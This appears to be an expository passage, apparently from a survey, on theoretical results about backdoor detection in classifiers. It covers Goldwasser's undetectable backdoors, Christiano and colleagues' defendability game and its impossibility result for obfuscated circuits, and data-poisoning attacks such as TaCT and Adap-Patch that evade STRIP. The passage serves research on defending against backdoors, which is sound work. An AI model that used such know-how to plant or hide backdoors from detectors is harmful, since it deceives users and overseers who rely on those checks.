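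Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient test. They conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", which is true in the sense that no efficient test can find every backdoor. STRIP and other tests still find many ordinary ones. The paper's second result also covers only a narrow class of learning methods, which does not include the training of all layers that is normal for modern image classifiers.

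An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), Shafi Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and colleagues give methods that remove backdoors without first detecting them. These methods work only when the correct labels follow certain simple mathematical patterns, and nobody has shown that the labels of photographs do.

### When a run-time detector can succeed

A run-time detector has an advantage over a customer who inspects only the model, because it can examine the suspicious input. In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2024), Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu describe this case as a game played with a class of functions F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

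The attacker chooses an honest function f from F and a distribution D of ordinary inputs. Chance then picks the trigger x* from D. The attacker must find another function f* in F that satisfies

f*(x*) ≠ f(x*)  and  Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D

This ε is the share of ordinary inputs on which the two functions differ, and is unrelated to the ε in differential privacy. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which. The class is defendable if some strategy succeeds with high enough probability. In this game a trigger is one complete input, whereas in most image attacks it is a pattern that works on many pictures.

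Christiano and colleagues show that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. The defender draws random inputs from D, labels them with the function it was given, and trains a new function on the labelled inputs. The defender flags the suspicious input if the new function and the original give different outputs on it.

Suppose f* differs from f on one input in 100,000 and the defender draws 1,000 examples. The chance that f and f* differ on any of them is at most about 1 per cent, so the new function is almost always trained on the same labels that f would have given. It is then likely to agree with f on the trigger, and so to disagree with f*. This argument requires the trigger to be chosen at random. An attacker who could choose it might pick an input that the new function gets wrong, and the defender's comparison would fail.

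If computing power is unlimited, whether a class is defendable depends mainly on its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender can succeed if ε is small compared with 1 divided by this dimension. With limited computing power, defending a class can be easier than learning it, and Christiano and colleagues give decision trees as an example.

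But they also show that no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size, written as circuits. The proof relies on a cryptographic method of scrambling a program so that nobody can efficiently find the part that handles the trigger. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so no efficient detector can be guaranteed to work for every network.

### What this means for attackers who control only data

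Both impossibility results assume an attacker with more power than someone who can only poison a dataset. In the signature construction, the attacker builds the signature check into the model, and in the game, the attacker can choose any function in the class. A data poisoner has to rely on the victim's training program to produce the backdoor. Neither result shows that ordinary training on a few poisoned examples could produce a signature check or a scrambled program, and there is no obvious way it could.

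The random-features result comes closer to normal training, but its attacker controls the random numbers and leaves the data alone. A poisoner has the opposite access, and the gradient-matching attacker could not even predict the random numbers. The theorem does not cover a developer who trains the model and generates the random numbers independently.

It is an open theoretical question whether a reliable and efficient detector exists for backdoors planted only through poisoned training data. TaCT and Adap-Patch, two attacks of this kind, both evade STRIP without any cryptography.
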